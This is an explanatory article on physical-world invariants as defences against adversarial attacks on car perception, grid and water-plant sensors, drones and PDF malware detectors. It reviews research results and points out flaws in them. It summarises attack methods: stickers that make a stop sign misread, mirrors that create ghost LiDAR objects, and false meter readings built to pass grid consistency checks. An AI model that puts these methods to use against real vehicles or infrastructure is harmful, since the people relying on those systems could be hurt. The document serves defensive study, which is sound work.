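# Physical-world constraints as invariants that limit attacks on perception systems

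## Sensors, adversarial attacks and the limits that physics sets

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of its surroundings. In an automated car, it locates other vehicles and interprets road signs for the software that plans and steers. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on such systems, describes a chain in which each stage assumes that the previous one was correct, so an error in perception can end in sudden braking or a collision. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately causes such an error by changing an object, a signal or data. A person looking at the same scene would often notice nothing important.

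Physics limits what the attacker can do. A car's sensors all measure the same scene, so one arrangement of solid objects has to account for every reading. A sign with eight corners in the camera image also has eight corners in a laser scan, and light does not pass through a lorry. A *physical constraint* is a fact about the world or a sensor that limits which readings can occur, whether or not any software checks it. An *invariant* expresses such a fact as a relation between the original input and the altered one that a permitted attack must preserve, such as "the sign keeps its shape".

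### What the sensors measure

A camera measures the light that arrives from each direction and stores it as a flat grid of pixels. It captures colour and print, so it is the sensor used to read signs. It does not measure distance, so software has to infer that from several images or from visual cues. The image is then processed by a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting millions of numbers to labelled examples. The network can detect objects, which means finding them and drawing a box around each one, and classify them, which means giving each a label such as "stop sign". Many networks do both at once and attach a confidence score to every box.

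LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sends out infrared laser pulses and times the echoes. Light covers the distance twice, so an echo that returns after t seconds comes from a surface at distance ct/2, where c is the speed of light; 200 nanoseconds corresponds to 30 metres. Distance and direction fix one point in space, and the points from one scan make up a *point cloud*. Other networks find objects in the cloud and output three-dimensional boxes. The points give shape and position precisely but become sparser with range. If a scanner's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, about forty points fall on a stop sign 76 centimetres wide at 30 metres, enough to suggest an outline, but only about four fall on it at 100 metres.

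Many cars also carry radar, which measures range and speed and copes well with fog and rain but resolves shapes poorly.

A localisation system estimates the car's own position and heading. A satellite receiver (for GPS or a similar system) supplies an absolute position. An inertial unit measures acceleration and rotation, which the system uses to update the estimate when the satellite signal drops out. A filter combines these sources, weighting each by its expected error. According to *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), self-driving cars need to know which lane they are in, so they typically match satellite or visual data against a detailed map and depend heavily on combining sensors. The car can then use its position to look up map features such as junctions, so an error in the position causes an error in the lookup.

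*Sensor fusion* combines data from several sensors into one estimate. Early fusion merges the data near the start, for example by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network extracts any features. Late fusion has each sensor's software produce its own bounding boxes, then matches a LiDAR box with a camera box if the two overlap enough in the image. Neither design has to include a *consistency check*, an explicit test of whether the readings or outputs could come from one physical scene. Khan and colleagues identify a lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors. Zhang and colleagues tabulate 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had evaluated only four under sensor fusion, so most published success rates are for a single sensor working alone.

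### The bounded-change model

Most research on adversarial attacks starts from a digital image and a limit on how far the attacker may change it. Write x for the image as a list of numbers, f for the classifier and y for the correct label. An adversarial perturbation is a change δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. In a targeted attack the output must also be a particular wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Without a limit on δ the definition would be empty, since the attacker could simply swap the stop sign for a picture of a speed limit sign. The usual limit is ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the p-norm is

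‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the three commonly used measures of distance between images. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The images within distance ε of the original image x form a *norm ball*, and the attacker may pick any of them.

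The model is popular because it turns the search for an attack into a standard optimisation problem and, for some classifiers, allows a proof that no change below a given size, the *certified radius*, can alter the answer. A small ε is also used as a proxy for a change that a person would not notice.

The p-norm is a poor measure of what people notice, though. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no value of p, from zero to infinity, fitted human perception. Several proposed replacements, including the structural similarity index and distances measured inside a neural network, didn't fit either. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation is almost invisible to people yet can be a large change in the norm, and that some changes with a small norm alter what people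 see.

### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical attack uses a perturbation well outside any small norm ball. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45". They designed the stickers to resemble graffiti, which most people see and ignore.

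Stickers on a stop sign can change an image far more than a common L∞ bound allows. In a 32-by-32 grey-scale image with brightness from 0 to 1, a bound of 8/255 lets each pixel change by about 0.03. If all 1,024 pixels change by that much, the L2 size of the change is about 1. Stickers that cover a hundred pixels and shift each by 0.5 have an L2 size of 5 and exceed the L∞ bound about sixteenfold, yet a driver still sees a vandalised stop sign.

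In other respects the norm ball allows the attacker too much. Eykholt and colleagues list obstacles that a digital attacker never meets. The camera's distance and angle change as the car approaches. Nobody can repaint the background behind a sign. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a very faint pattern, which is the ideal attack under a p-norm, may be too faint for the camera to register at all. So the *action space*, the set of altered inputs an attacker can produce, allows large changes on the surface of the sign and almost no control anywhere else, unlike a ball around the original image. An attack is *physically realisable* if somebody can carry it out by changing real objects or real signals, and not only by editing data.

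The team first tested the stickers at 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign, and the classifier gave the intended wrong label every time. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a smartphone camera on the car and classified every tenth frame. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the intended wrong output, was 84.8%. An attempt counted only if the classifier had labelled the clean sign correctly under the same conditions. Some successes were narrow, such as the one at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier's confidence was 0.37 for Speed Limit 45 and 0.31 for Stop.

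These results are for a classifier alone, not a whole car. The researchers had full access to the network and cut the sign out of each image by hand. With less careful cropping, the network misclassified the sign 90% of the time and gave the intended wrong label 70% of the time on average.

Production cars have proved harder to fool. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published sticker methods, including Eykholt's, and tested them on four recent car models. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers against public networks, aiming to stop the cars from recognising the signs at all. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 never worked. The other two, one of which used Eykholt's method, defeated the same car's stop-sign function in all three runs. The overall success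 rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on networks the attacker could not inspect.

The way these cars store detections may partly explain this. Three of the four remembered a detected sign until they had driven past its location, even when it had been out of view for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car could detect it. Making the car detect a nonexistent sign is easier, because one success is enough. The sticker attack is therefore a real weakness in some products, but the 2017 figures are a poor guide to how often it would work on the road.

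### Passive and active attacks

Stickers are a *passive attack*, in which the attacker alters an object or scene and the sensors then measure it as usual. In an *active attack*, or spoofing, the attacker sends false signals to a sensor, such as laser pulses that imitate LiDAR echoes or radio signals that imitate those of satellites. Passive attacks tend to cause errors of interpretation, as when a network misinterprets an accurate image of a stickered sign, whereas spoofing tends to make the measurement itself false. Projecting an image onto a sign doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it changes the sign's appearance without anyone touching the sign or aiming anything at the camera.

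Active and passive attacks have different practical limits. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) notes that injecting false LiDAR echoes requires precise synchronisation and a direct line of sight to the sensor. Zhang and colleagues add that angle and distance restrict what an attacker can inject, and that injecting false objects within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors. False satellite signals often achieve only metre-level precision, and the other inputs to localisation dilute their effect further. A passive attacker needs no transmitting equipment near the car, but must physically reproduce a pattern worked out beforehand under idealised conditions, and the pattern must keep working as the view changes.

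For years, attackers generally altered objects to fool cameras and sent false signals to fool LiDAR. Recent work shows that passive attacks, which send no signal, can fool LiDAR too. *MirrorGuard* (2026) describes roadside mirrors that redirect a LiDAR's own beams, so that the car brakes for a *ghost object*, one that the system detects but that isn't there. The materials cost tens of dollars. The mirrors produce a false point cloud because the software calculates each point as if the pulse had travelled out and back in a straight line. Passive attacks can also disrupt localisation. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), Lao, Zhang and colleagues covered key regions of a scene with material that absorbs near-infrared light. On Autoware, an automated-driving platform, hiding only a few such regions made the car's estimated position drift noticeably.

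Any one invariant resists only some of these attacks. A requirement that a sign's shape stay the same resists a flat sticker, which cannot change the sign's outline, but false laser echoes might change the outline that the LiDAR measures. The rule that solid objects block the view behind them can expose a ghost object, but it cannot expose a real cardboard box placed in the road, because the box does block the view. Stickers don't affect whether the car is at a junction, but false satellite signals can change the car's estimate of where it is.

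### One sign, three readings

Suppose a car approaches a junction in the United States where the stop sign carries stickers like Eykholt's. The camera's classifier outputs "Speed Limit 45". Once the car is close enough to collect a few dozen LiDAR points from the sign, they trace a flat octagon, but American speed limit signs are rectangles. The localisation system places the car just short of a junction on the map, where a stop sign is likely and a 45 mph sign is not.

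Each of the three results looks ordinary on its own. An octagonal sign with stickers on it beside a junction explains all the raw measurements, but no plausible scene fits both those measurements and the camera's label.

Fusion alone may not reveal the conflict. A late-fusion system compares the camera's box with the LiDAR's box and, because they overlap almost perfectly, merges them into one object. The label still comes from the camera, since the point cloud doesn't capture print, but the wrong label now appears to be supported by both sensors. A consistency check would compare the label with the object's shape or with the map. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues trace how a misread sign leads to a traffic violation and mark that path as depending on the absence of map data.

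Chandrasekaran and colleagues described this idea in terms of invariants in May 2019, in *Enhancing ML Robustness Using Physical-World Constraints*. Their main example was a road-sign classifier that also uses LiDAR and location, and they considered attackers who make large pixel changes without altering how a person reads the sign. A December 2019 revision, retitled *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, narrowed the threat model (the definition of what the attacker can do) to changes of bounded p-norm that people would not notice. This fits the paper's certified radii, which are also p-norm distances, but it formally excludes a stop sign with stickers on it. The team did test stickers on real signs, and found that the LiDAR's depth measurements stayed the same. The revision also excludes LiDAR spoofing, which it describes as difficult to carry out. Six years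 later, Zhang and colleagues regard such spoofing as demonstrated on certain hardware.

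## How an invariant shrinks the set of possible attacks

Writing an invariant as a set makes it easier to work out which attacks it excludes. Let X be the set of all possible inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define an invariant as a relation I ⊆ X × X, a set of pairs (x, x̃) of an original input and an altered one. An attack is permitted if its pair is in I. For example, a norm ball corresponds to the set of pairs with ‖x − x̃‖ₚ ≤ ε. The paper also uses three other forms.

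The simplest invariant is a preserved shape. Let S(x) be the shape of the sign in input x. A pair (x, x̃) belongs to I if and only if S(x) = S(x̃), so an attacker may cover an octagonal sign with stickers but may not cut it into a rectangle.

Another form of invariant preserves a *label group*, a set of labels that share a property, such as all circular signs. Every label belongs to exactly one group. A pair belongs to I if the correct labels of x and x̃ are in the same group. A system enforces this by allowing only labels from that group. The attacker might still get one circular sign misread as another, but not as a stop sign.

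In the last form, the input is a list of numerical features, and the attacker cannot change the first k. These might be readings from a sensor the attacker cannot reach.

Unlike a norm ball, the shape relation doesn't limit the size of a change, so it would permit someone to repaint the whole sign. Whether the relation holds also depends on how software computes S. If S estimates the outline from camera pixels, a sticker that distorts the estimate breaks the relation by making S(x̃) differ from S(x), even though the metal is still an octagon.

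### The smallest successful change

For a given input x with correct label y, let T be the attacker's action space. The smallest change that fools a classifier f has size

m(T) = min { ‖x̃ − x‖ : x̃ ∈ T and f(x̃) ≠ y }.

An invariant leaves the attacker only those members of T whose pair with x belongs to I. Call this smaller set T ∩ I. Everything in it is also in T, so its smallest successful change cannot be smaller than the old one:

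m(T ∩ I) ≥ m(T).

If nothing in T ∩ I fools the classifier, m(T ∩ I) is infinite.

The inequality is strict only if every smallest successful change lies outside I. Suppose only two alterations fool a sign classifier, a bent edge of size 2 and a sticker of size 3. A shape invariant excludes the bent edge and raises the minimum from 2 to 3. If the sizes were swapped, the invariant would still exclude the bent edge, but the minimum would stay at 2. A long list of excluded attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection, because the smallest attack may not be on it.

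The argument also assumes that f stays the same. Retraining the classifier to use the invariant can do much more, as the next example shows.

### A two-class example

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which high accuracy and resistance to attack provably conflict. Each sample has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

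- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

With p = 0.95, d = 200 and η = 0.3, one weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time, but the average of all 200 has the right sign 99.999% of the time. The average has mean ηy and variance 1/d, so its sign is right with probability Φ(η√d) = Φ(4.24), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

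An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.6 cannot flip the sign of x₁, but can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.3y to −0.3y. The average then indicates the wrong class as reliably as it indicated the right one before the attack.

A classifier that combines the strong feature with the weak ones still has this problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy without an attack (natural accuracy) is at least 1 − γ, its accuracy under attack (adversarial accuracy) is at most γp/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and 99% natural accuracy, adversarial accuracy is at most 0.01 × 19 = 19%.

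The 19% comes from how the classifier must treat conflicting evidence. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all samples can err on at most a fifth of the 5% in which x₁ is wrong, so it must follow the weak features against x₁ at least four times in five. The attacker then reverses the weak features. Each of the 95% of samples where x₁ is right now looks like an ordinary sample of the opposite class in which x₁ is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all samples. In the other 5%, all the evidence now favours the wrong class, and a classifier that got more of these right would lose more than it gained on the 95%.

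More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution. A classifier that uses x₁ alone avoids the conflict but reaches only 95% accuracy, with or without an attack.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues keep the same attacker but make k of the weak features untouchable. The sign of the average of those k is right with probability

p′ = Φ(η√k).

If k ≥ 9/η², then η√k ≥ 3 and p′ is at least Φ(3), about 99.87%. A classifier that uses only this average has the same accuracy under attack, because the attacker cannot change its inputs. With η = 0.3, this level of accuracy requires 100 protected features out of 200, while 19 are enough for 90%. The team's simulation with d = 200 also gave adversarial accuracy above 90% with k much smaller than d.

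If η is only 3/√d, about the minimum for 99% natural accuracy, then 9/η² equals d and every weak feature needs protection. Protecting only some of them is enough only when the data contain more evidence than ordinary classification requires.

The paper's formula for p′ has a misprint. It reads 1 − Φ⁻¹(−η√k), but Φ⁻¹ takes a probability as input and −η√k is negative. The correct expression is 1 − Φ(−η√k), which equals Φ(η√k).

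The paper also puts p′ in place of p in the theorem, to argue that both accuracies can now approach 99%. With p′ = 0.9987, the limit on adversarial accuracy for a classifier with 99% natural accuracy becomes about 740%. Because this is above 100%, the theorem no longer restricts adversarial accuracy, but that doesn't prove that any particular classifier is robust. For example, if 100 of the 200 weak features are protected, a classifier that averages all 200 with equal weight still falls to 50% accuracy, because the attacker reverses the other 100 and the two halves cancel. The proof of robustness comes from the direct calculation for the classifier that uses only protected features.

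For small k, the substitution is wrong. With one protected feature, p′ is 0.62, and the formula would limit a classifier with 95% natural accuracy to about 8% accuracy under attack. But the classifier that uses only x₁ still gets 95% under attack.

### When a robust classifier is hard to find

In other tasks a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm can learn it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, built such a task from two standard tools. A pseudorandom function F turns a string r into one bit with the help of a secret key, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, so that a decoder can recover it after someone has altered some of the bits. The samples are

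- class 0: 0, Encode(r, F(r))
- class 1: 1, Encode(r, 1 − F(r)).

The first bit reveals the label, so classifying unaltered samples is trivial. Once an attacker erases that bit, only the encoded part is left. Someone with the key can still decode r, compute F(r) and compare it with the last bit of the message, even if the attacker has altered nearly a quarter of the code. A learner without the key has to predict F(r) and can do essentially no better than guessing.

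Chandrasekaran and colleagues remove the difficulty by imposing an invariant that stops the attacker from changing the first bit, so reading that bit gives 100% accuracy. In their weaker version, each sample starts with three copies of the label and the attacker may flip at most one, so a majority vote is always right. The same reasoning applies to redundant sensors if an attacker can compromise only a minority of them.

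This proves that a hardness result can depend on what the attacker may change, but its relevance to road signs is doubtful. Degwekar and colleagues show that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, the task yields a one-way function, a basic building block of cryptography. They would be very surprised if natural image tasks yielded one, so this kind of hardness may not be why image classifiers are fragile.

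In both examples, the protected features are also enough to determine the label, but physical invariants usually only narrow down the possibilities. An octagon identifies an American stop sign, but a rectangle could be any of dozens of signs. To tell those signs apart, the classifier still relies on features that the attacker can change, although having fewer labels to separate can increase its certified radius.

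### Constraints of nature and assumptions of the defender

The inequality m(T ∩ I) ≥ m(T) holds for any relation, even one a defender made up. Whether the relation protects a real system depends on what keeps the attacker inside I.

Some invariants describe natural limits on what an attacker can do. For example, no printer can produce a colour outside its range. If I describes a limit of this kind, the real action space T already lies inside it, so T ∩ I = T and real attacks are as easy as before. Including I only improves the estimate of the danger, which was too high when the evaluation let the attacker choose any colour.

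Other constraints hold for genuine measurements but not for falsified ones. Two sensors facing the same solid object should agree on its position, but an attacker who sends false signals to one of them can make them disagree. Such a constraint limits the attacker only if the system checks for violations and acts on them.

A defender can also just assume a constraint, for instance that nobody will spoof the LiDAR. If the assumption is false, the attacker can still choose anything in T, and a robustness figure calculated for T ∩ I is too high. The claim that an attacker can't change the k features in the two-class example is this kind of assumption until someone identifies a mechanism that protects them.

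### Electricity and water meters

Power grids are a clear example because their constraints are exact equations that operators already check. Kirchhoff's current law says that the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. For example, a meter on the inflow might read 10 amperes while meters on the two outgoing branches read 6 and 4. If an attacker raises only the first reading to 15, the readings no longer balance, and the operator's error check discards the data. If the attacker controls all three meters, they can report 15, 9 and 6, which passes the check because the readings still balance.

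*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the general form. If the list of readings M satisfies the linear equations AM = b, false readings M + Δ also satisfy them exactly when AΔ = 0. With r compromised meters and n independent equations, the attacker can change the readings in r − n independent directions, which is two for the three meters above. The paper argues that in practice an attacker can always find a valid change, but this assumes the attacker controls enough meters. Someone who controls only the inflow meter cannot change its reading without breaking the equation.

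The team tested attacks on two neural networks that detect falsified readings. One monitored 46 power-flow readings in a simulated grid. The other used data from a water-treatment testbed, where the attacker controlled up to seven flow meters whose readings had to satisfy inequalities, such as one meter never reading more than another. On ordinary test data, the networks were 98.3% and 97.2% accurate. The table gives the share of attacks that each network detected, followed by the size of the injected change (its L2 norm). The attacker wants a large change because larger errors in the readings do more damage.

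| System and compromised readings | No constraints | Constraints, full knowledge | Constraints, limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 10 | 0%; 4,077 | 0%; 2,528 | 14.4%; 1,843 |
| Grid, 13 | 0%; 8,404 | 0%; 4,984 | 4.3%; 4,787 |
| Grid, 15 | 0%; 7,979 | 0%; 7,029 | 28.1%; 9,079 |
| Water, 2 | 0%; 3.24 | 0%; 0.74 | 1.3%; 0.31 |
| Water, 5 | 0%; 2.85 | 0%; 0.75 | 2.3%; 0.34 |
| Water, 7 | 0%; 4.31 | 2%; 1.05 | 1.1%; 0.41 |

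Attackers with limited knowledge could not inspect the network or see the uncompromised readings, but they did know the physical equations and inequalities.

The constraints barely helped the networks detect the attacks, but they limited the damage, especially in the water system, where constrained attackers with full knowledge injected changes about three-quarters smaller than those of unconstrained attackers. In the grid, the reduction was between 12% and 41%.

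Constraints were much more effective against an attack that did not fully account for them. Li and colleagues also tried an earlier method by Erba and colleagues, which uses a neural network to make false readings resemble normal ones. In the grid, this method evaded the detector every time, but over 90% of its examples broke the physical equations, so the operator's existing error check would have removed them.

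Compromising more meters didn't always make evasion easier. The paper attributes this to the extra constraints, but it probably reflects the limits of the search method. If the operator checks the same equations no matter how many meters are compromised, an extra meter can't hurt an ideal attacker, who can leave its reading unchanged.

### Rules learned from data

Few systems come with a list of equations. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) instead learned the constraints from examples, using a procedure published by Leslie Valiant. The procedure starts with every rule that the chosen format can express. It then goes through the observations one at a time and deletes each rule that an observation breaks, so the remaining rules hold for all the observations.

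Suppose each record of network traffic lists a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH, DNS or NTP), and the data contain SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The record of DNS over UDP violates the candidate rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP", which is therefore discarded. Two rules that survive are "the protocol is TCP or the service is DNS or NTP" and "the protocol is UDP or the service is SSH or DNS". The first excludes SSH over UDP and the second excludes NTP over TCP, the two combinations absent from the data.

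If the rule format allows every possible rule, the rules that fit the training data accept only the exact combinations found there and reject all new inputs, including legitimate ones. Rules in a simpler format accept more legitimate inputs but also more impossible ones. Sheatsley and colleagues chose the most permissive setting, which favours the attacker. Even so, the learned rules rejected 1.7% of ordinary test records in a network-intrusion dataset and 0.45% in a dataset of phishing websites.

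They then ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the features to increase the classifier's error. Up to 82% of the resulting examples broke the learned rules. They next tried to repair these examples with a logic solver that could change up to a fifth of the features. The solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing examples, and many of the repaired ones were no longer misclassified. At best, enforcing the rules raised accuracy under attack by 34%.

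That figure is for an attack that ignores the rules while it searches. The team also built an *adaptive attack*, designed with knowledge of the defence. It changes only the most influential feature at each step, so it disturbs fewer relationships between features. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke the rules, compared with nearly 60% for the standard attack, and the solver could repair almost all of them.

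A later study of the same intrusion dataset, *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The team applied handwritten rules to the output of seven published attacks and found up to 80.3% of the examples invalid. Discarding these reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. The team judged an attack that modifies only a few features to be the most practical in the real world. The study filtered finished examples and did not let the attackers search again within the rules, so it is better evidence of how much ordinary evaluations exaggerate the threat than of what a determined attacker could do.

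### Features that malware cannot lose

An invariant can also come from the attacker's goal. A malicious PDF file is useless to its author if it no longer runs its harmful code. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop that code from working. One detector they studied, SL2013, records whether each of 6,087 structural elements is present in a file, and only eight of these features are conserved. When the team instead selected eight features by statistical usefulness, only three were conserved, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. A missing author name, for example, may indicate malware, but an attacker can easily add one.

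The main test was an automated attack that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, then runs each version in an isolated environment to confirm that it is still malicious. Robustness is the share of 100 malicious files for which the attack failed. It was 16% for SL2013 and 2% for Hidost, a related detector.

The team then retrained both detectors on simulated attacks. When the simulated attacker could change any feature, with a penalty for each change, robustness rose to 62% and 70%. When the simulation held the conserved features fixed, robustness rose to 87% and 100%. Training against the weaker but more realistic attacker gave the better defence, probably because a detector trained against an attacker who can delete anything learns not to rely on the features that real attackers have to keep.

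Retraining directly on the real attack did about as well against that attack, with 96% and 98%. But MalGAN, a different published attack, reduced the robustness of most detectors trained this way to 0%, while detectors trained with conserved features stayed at 100%.

Using conserved features alone worked less well. An SL2013 classifier that used only its eight conserved features resisted the main attack every time, but at a 4% false-alarm rate it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files. The team then built an adaptive attack on a third detector, which has 135 features, four of them conserved. The attack disguised the relevant parts of the file so that the detector's software no longer registered them. This changed the recorded features even though the harmful code still ran and had the same requirements. A classifier that used only the four conserved features detected none of the attacks,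 while the one retrained on all 135, with the four held fixed in the simulated attacks, detected 98%.

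## Where invariants come from and how to test them

Designers can get an invariant from domain knowledge, from a physical model of a sensor or vehicle, or from patterns in recorded data. A traffic regulation or a law of motion gives a reason to expect the invariant to hold for new inputs, but a pattern in data does not, so it needs more testing before anyone relies on it.

### Rules that people already know

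Road signs suit this approach because regulators gave them redundant features. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out, a stop sign's shape, colour and location each narrow down what the sign can be, and a designer can write a rule for each without any training data.

The rules differ in strength. Anyone can change a sign's colour with paint, and a colour check relies on the same camera that stickers fool. The location rule has exceptions, since school buses carry folding stop signs and road workers hold up portable ones, often far from any junction. The outline is the strongest of the three, because changing it means cutting or replacing the metal, which passing drivers might notice, and because LiDAR can measure it without the camera.

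The team also applied domain knowledge to speech, using a system that sorted recordings by the speaker's gender before identifying the speaker among 1,172 people. The average certified radius roughly doubled. But the gender classifier takes the same recording as its input, so an attacker can target it too. According to the paper's analysis, the guarantee for the whole system is only as large as the smallest guarantee among its classifiers.

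### Equations for a sensor or a vehicle

Some physical models need almost no fitting. In a simple camera model, an object of width w at distance d spans about fw/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a stop sign 76 centimetres wide spans about 25 pixels at 30 metres. If the LiDAR measures 30 metres but the sign spans 50 pixels, the sign must be about 1.5 metres wide, too large for a standard stop sign. Optics also implies that a solid object leaves an empty region, or shadow, behind it in a LiDAR scan.

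Vehicle dynamics take more work because the equations contain quantities that differ between vehicles. In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) developed a method for drones and small ground robots. They call the resulting relations control invariants because they depend on the control software as well as on physics. For a four-rotor drone, the method works as follows.

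1. Write the equations with unknown coefficients. Mass times acceleration equals thrust plus gravity plus drag, and a difference in speed between two opposite rotors makes the drone roll. Another equation describes the controller, the software that sets the rotor speeds according to the gap between the target angle and the measured one. The team used a standard textbook controller as an approximation, so all four-rotor drones share one template.
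2. Fit the coefficients. The team recorded target and measured values during 20 missions per vehicle and used standard software to find the best fit. The fit for one drone stopped improving after about five missions.
3. Choose a time window. The simplified model lags behind the real drone in some manoeuvres. The team aligned the predicted and measured recordings and used the largest lag, 2.6 seconds for this drone, as the window.
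4. Set an error threshold. This is the largest error that built up within any window during the normal missions, which was 91.

For the drone's roll angle, the fitted model is

x₁′ = 0.9884x₁ − 0.0493x₂ − 0.0242x₃ + 0.0025u
x₂′ = 0.0025x₁ + 0.9999x₂
x₃′ = 0.0025x₂ + x₃
y = 1.8651x₁ + 16.8655x₂ + 10.0631x₃

where u is the target angle, y is the predicted angle, and x₁ to x₃ describe the drone's current state. A prime marks the value at the next time step. If the target stays at 10 degrees, the prediction settles at about 10.4 degrees.

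During a flight, the monitor averages the squared difference between the predicted and measured angles and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold. At the end of each window, it clears the error and restarts the prediction from the measured state. The paper gives the threshold as 91 degrees, but the algorithm squares the errors, so 91 corresponds to a typical deviation of √91, or about 9.5 degrees.

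Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, some real and some simulated. They imitated attacks by using software to alter sensor readings, motor signals or control settings. The monitor detected every attack, on average 0.2 seconds after it began, and raised no false alarms in 20 new normal missions per vehicle. A model fitted to one drone mispredicted that drone's behavior when it ran different control software. The invariant therefore needs refitting after a software change, and probably after a large change in payload.

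### Groups found by clustering

For data with readable categories, such as network traffic, Sheatsley and colleagues learned explicit rules. Pixels don't have such categories, so the December 2019 revision by Chandrasekaran and colleagues looks for label groups inside a trained network instead:

1. Embed the data. Run every image through the network and record the output of an intermediate layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding, and images that the network processes similarly have similar embeddings.
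2. Cluster the embeddings into k clusters.
3. Verify that there really are k clusters and that they are separate.
4. Form label groups by collecting the labels that occur in each cluster. If the groups overlap, reassign labels until they don't.
5. Train a root classifier to choose the group. A leaf classifier for each group then chooses the label.

The algorithm doesn't specify how far apart the clusters must be or how to reassign a label. Its overlap test checks only for labels that occur in every cluster, so three clusters with labels {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} would pass even though each label occurs in two of them. This problem doesn't arise with two clusters, the number used in the experiments.

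The team tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Clustering split the digits into {0, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8} and {1, 4, 7, 9}. For CIFAR-10, the team instead looked at which classes a network confused with each other and separated living things from objects, a split that a person could easily have suggested.

All the classifiers were trained on attacked images (adversarial training). In the main test, the attacker tried to fool the root first, and tried the leaf only if that failed. The last row below is the average over both leaves, weighted by the number of test images.

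| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single classifier, no attack | 98.79% | 83.68% |
| Root and leaves, no attack | 97.51% | 85.37% |
| Single classifier, under attack | 87.13% | 38.77% |
| Root and leaves, under attack | 84.72% | 45.46% |
| Root alone, under attack | 93.68% | 84.25% |
| Leaves alone, under attack | 86.3% | 52.1% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing among fewer labels made the leaves much more robust than the single classifier, and this gain outweighed the errors the root added. On MNIST, the leaves were no more robust than the single classifier, so the root only gave the attacker a second target.

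Both results are less certain than they look. The paper's appendix lists the single MNIST classifier's accuracy under attack as 82.35% instead of 87.13%, which would turn the loss of 2.4 percentage points into a similar gain. On CIFAR-10, the same training method reached 44.72% in a published benchmark. The gain is therefore 6.7 points over the team's own baseline but only 0.7 over the benchmark.

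### Invariants proposed by language models

Writing equations for every installation takes a lot of expert time. In *INVARLLM*, Abshari, Shi and colleagues (2024) had language models propose the equations and used data only to filter them. They tested the method on recordings from a water-treatment testbed and a water-distribution testbed.

The language models read the manuals and diagrams and propose equations with unknown coefficients, such as

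rate of change of the tank's level = c₁ × inflow − c₂ × outflow.

Language models propose the equations without access to any sensor data, so some of the proposals are wrong. A statistical test then removes equations whose two sides depend only weakly on each other in the recordings. The test kept 38 of the 80 different equations that five models proposed for the treatment system, and 12 of 74 for the distribution system.

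To detect attacks, the software repeatedly refits each equation to a sliding window of recent data. If an attack starts partway through the window, no single set of coefficients fits the data from both before and after the start, and the error jumps. The method detected 29 of 36 attacks on the treatment system and 13 of 15 on the distribution system, and every alarm overlapped a real attack. Normal drift causes few false alarms because the coefficients can change. For the same reason, a false reading that drifts slowly enough would presumably go unnoticed. During one attack that lasted more than ten hours, the alarm sounded at the beginning and the end but stopped in between, when the window contained only falsified data.

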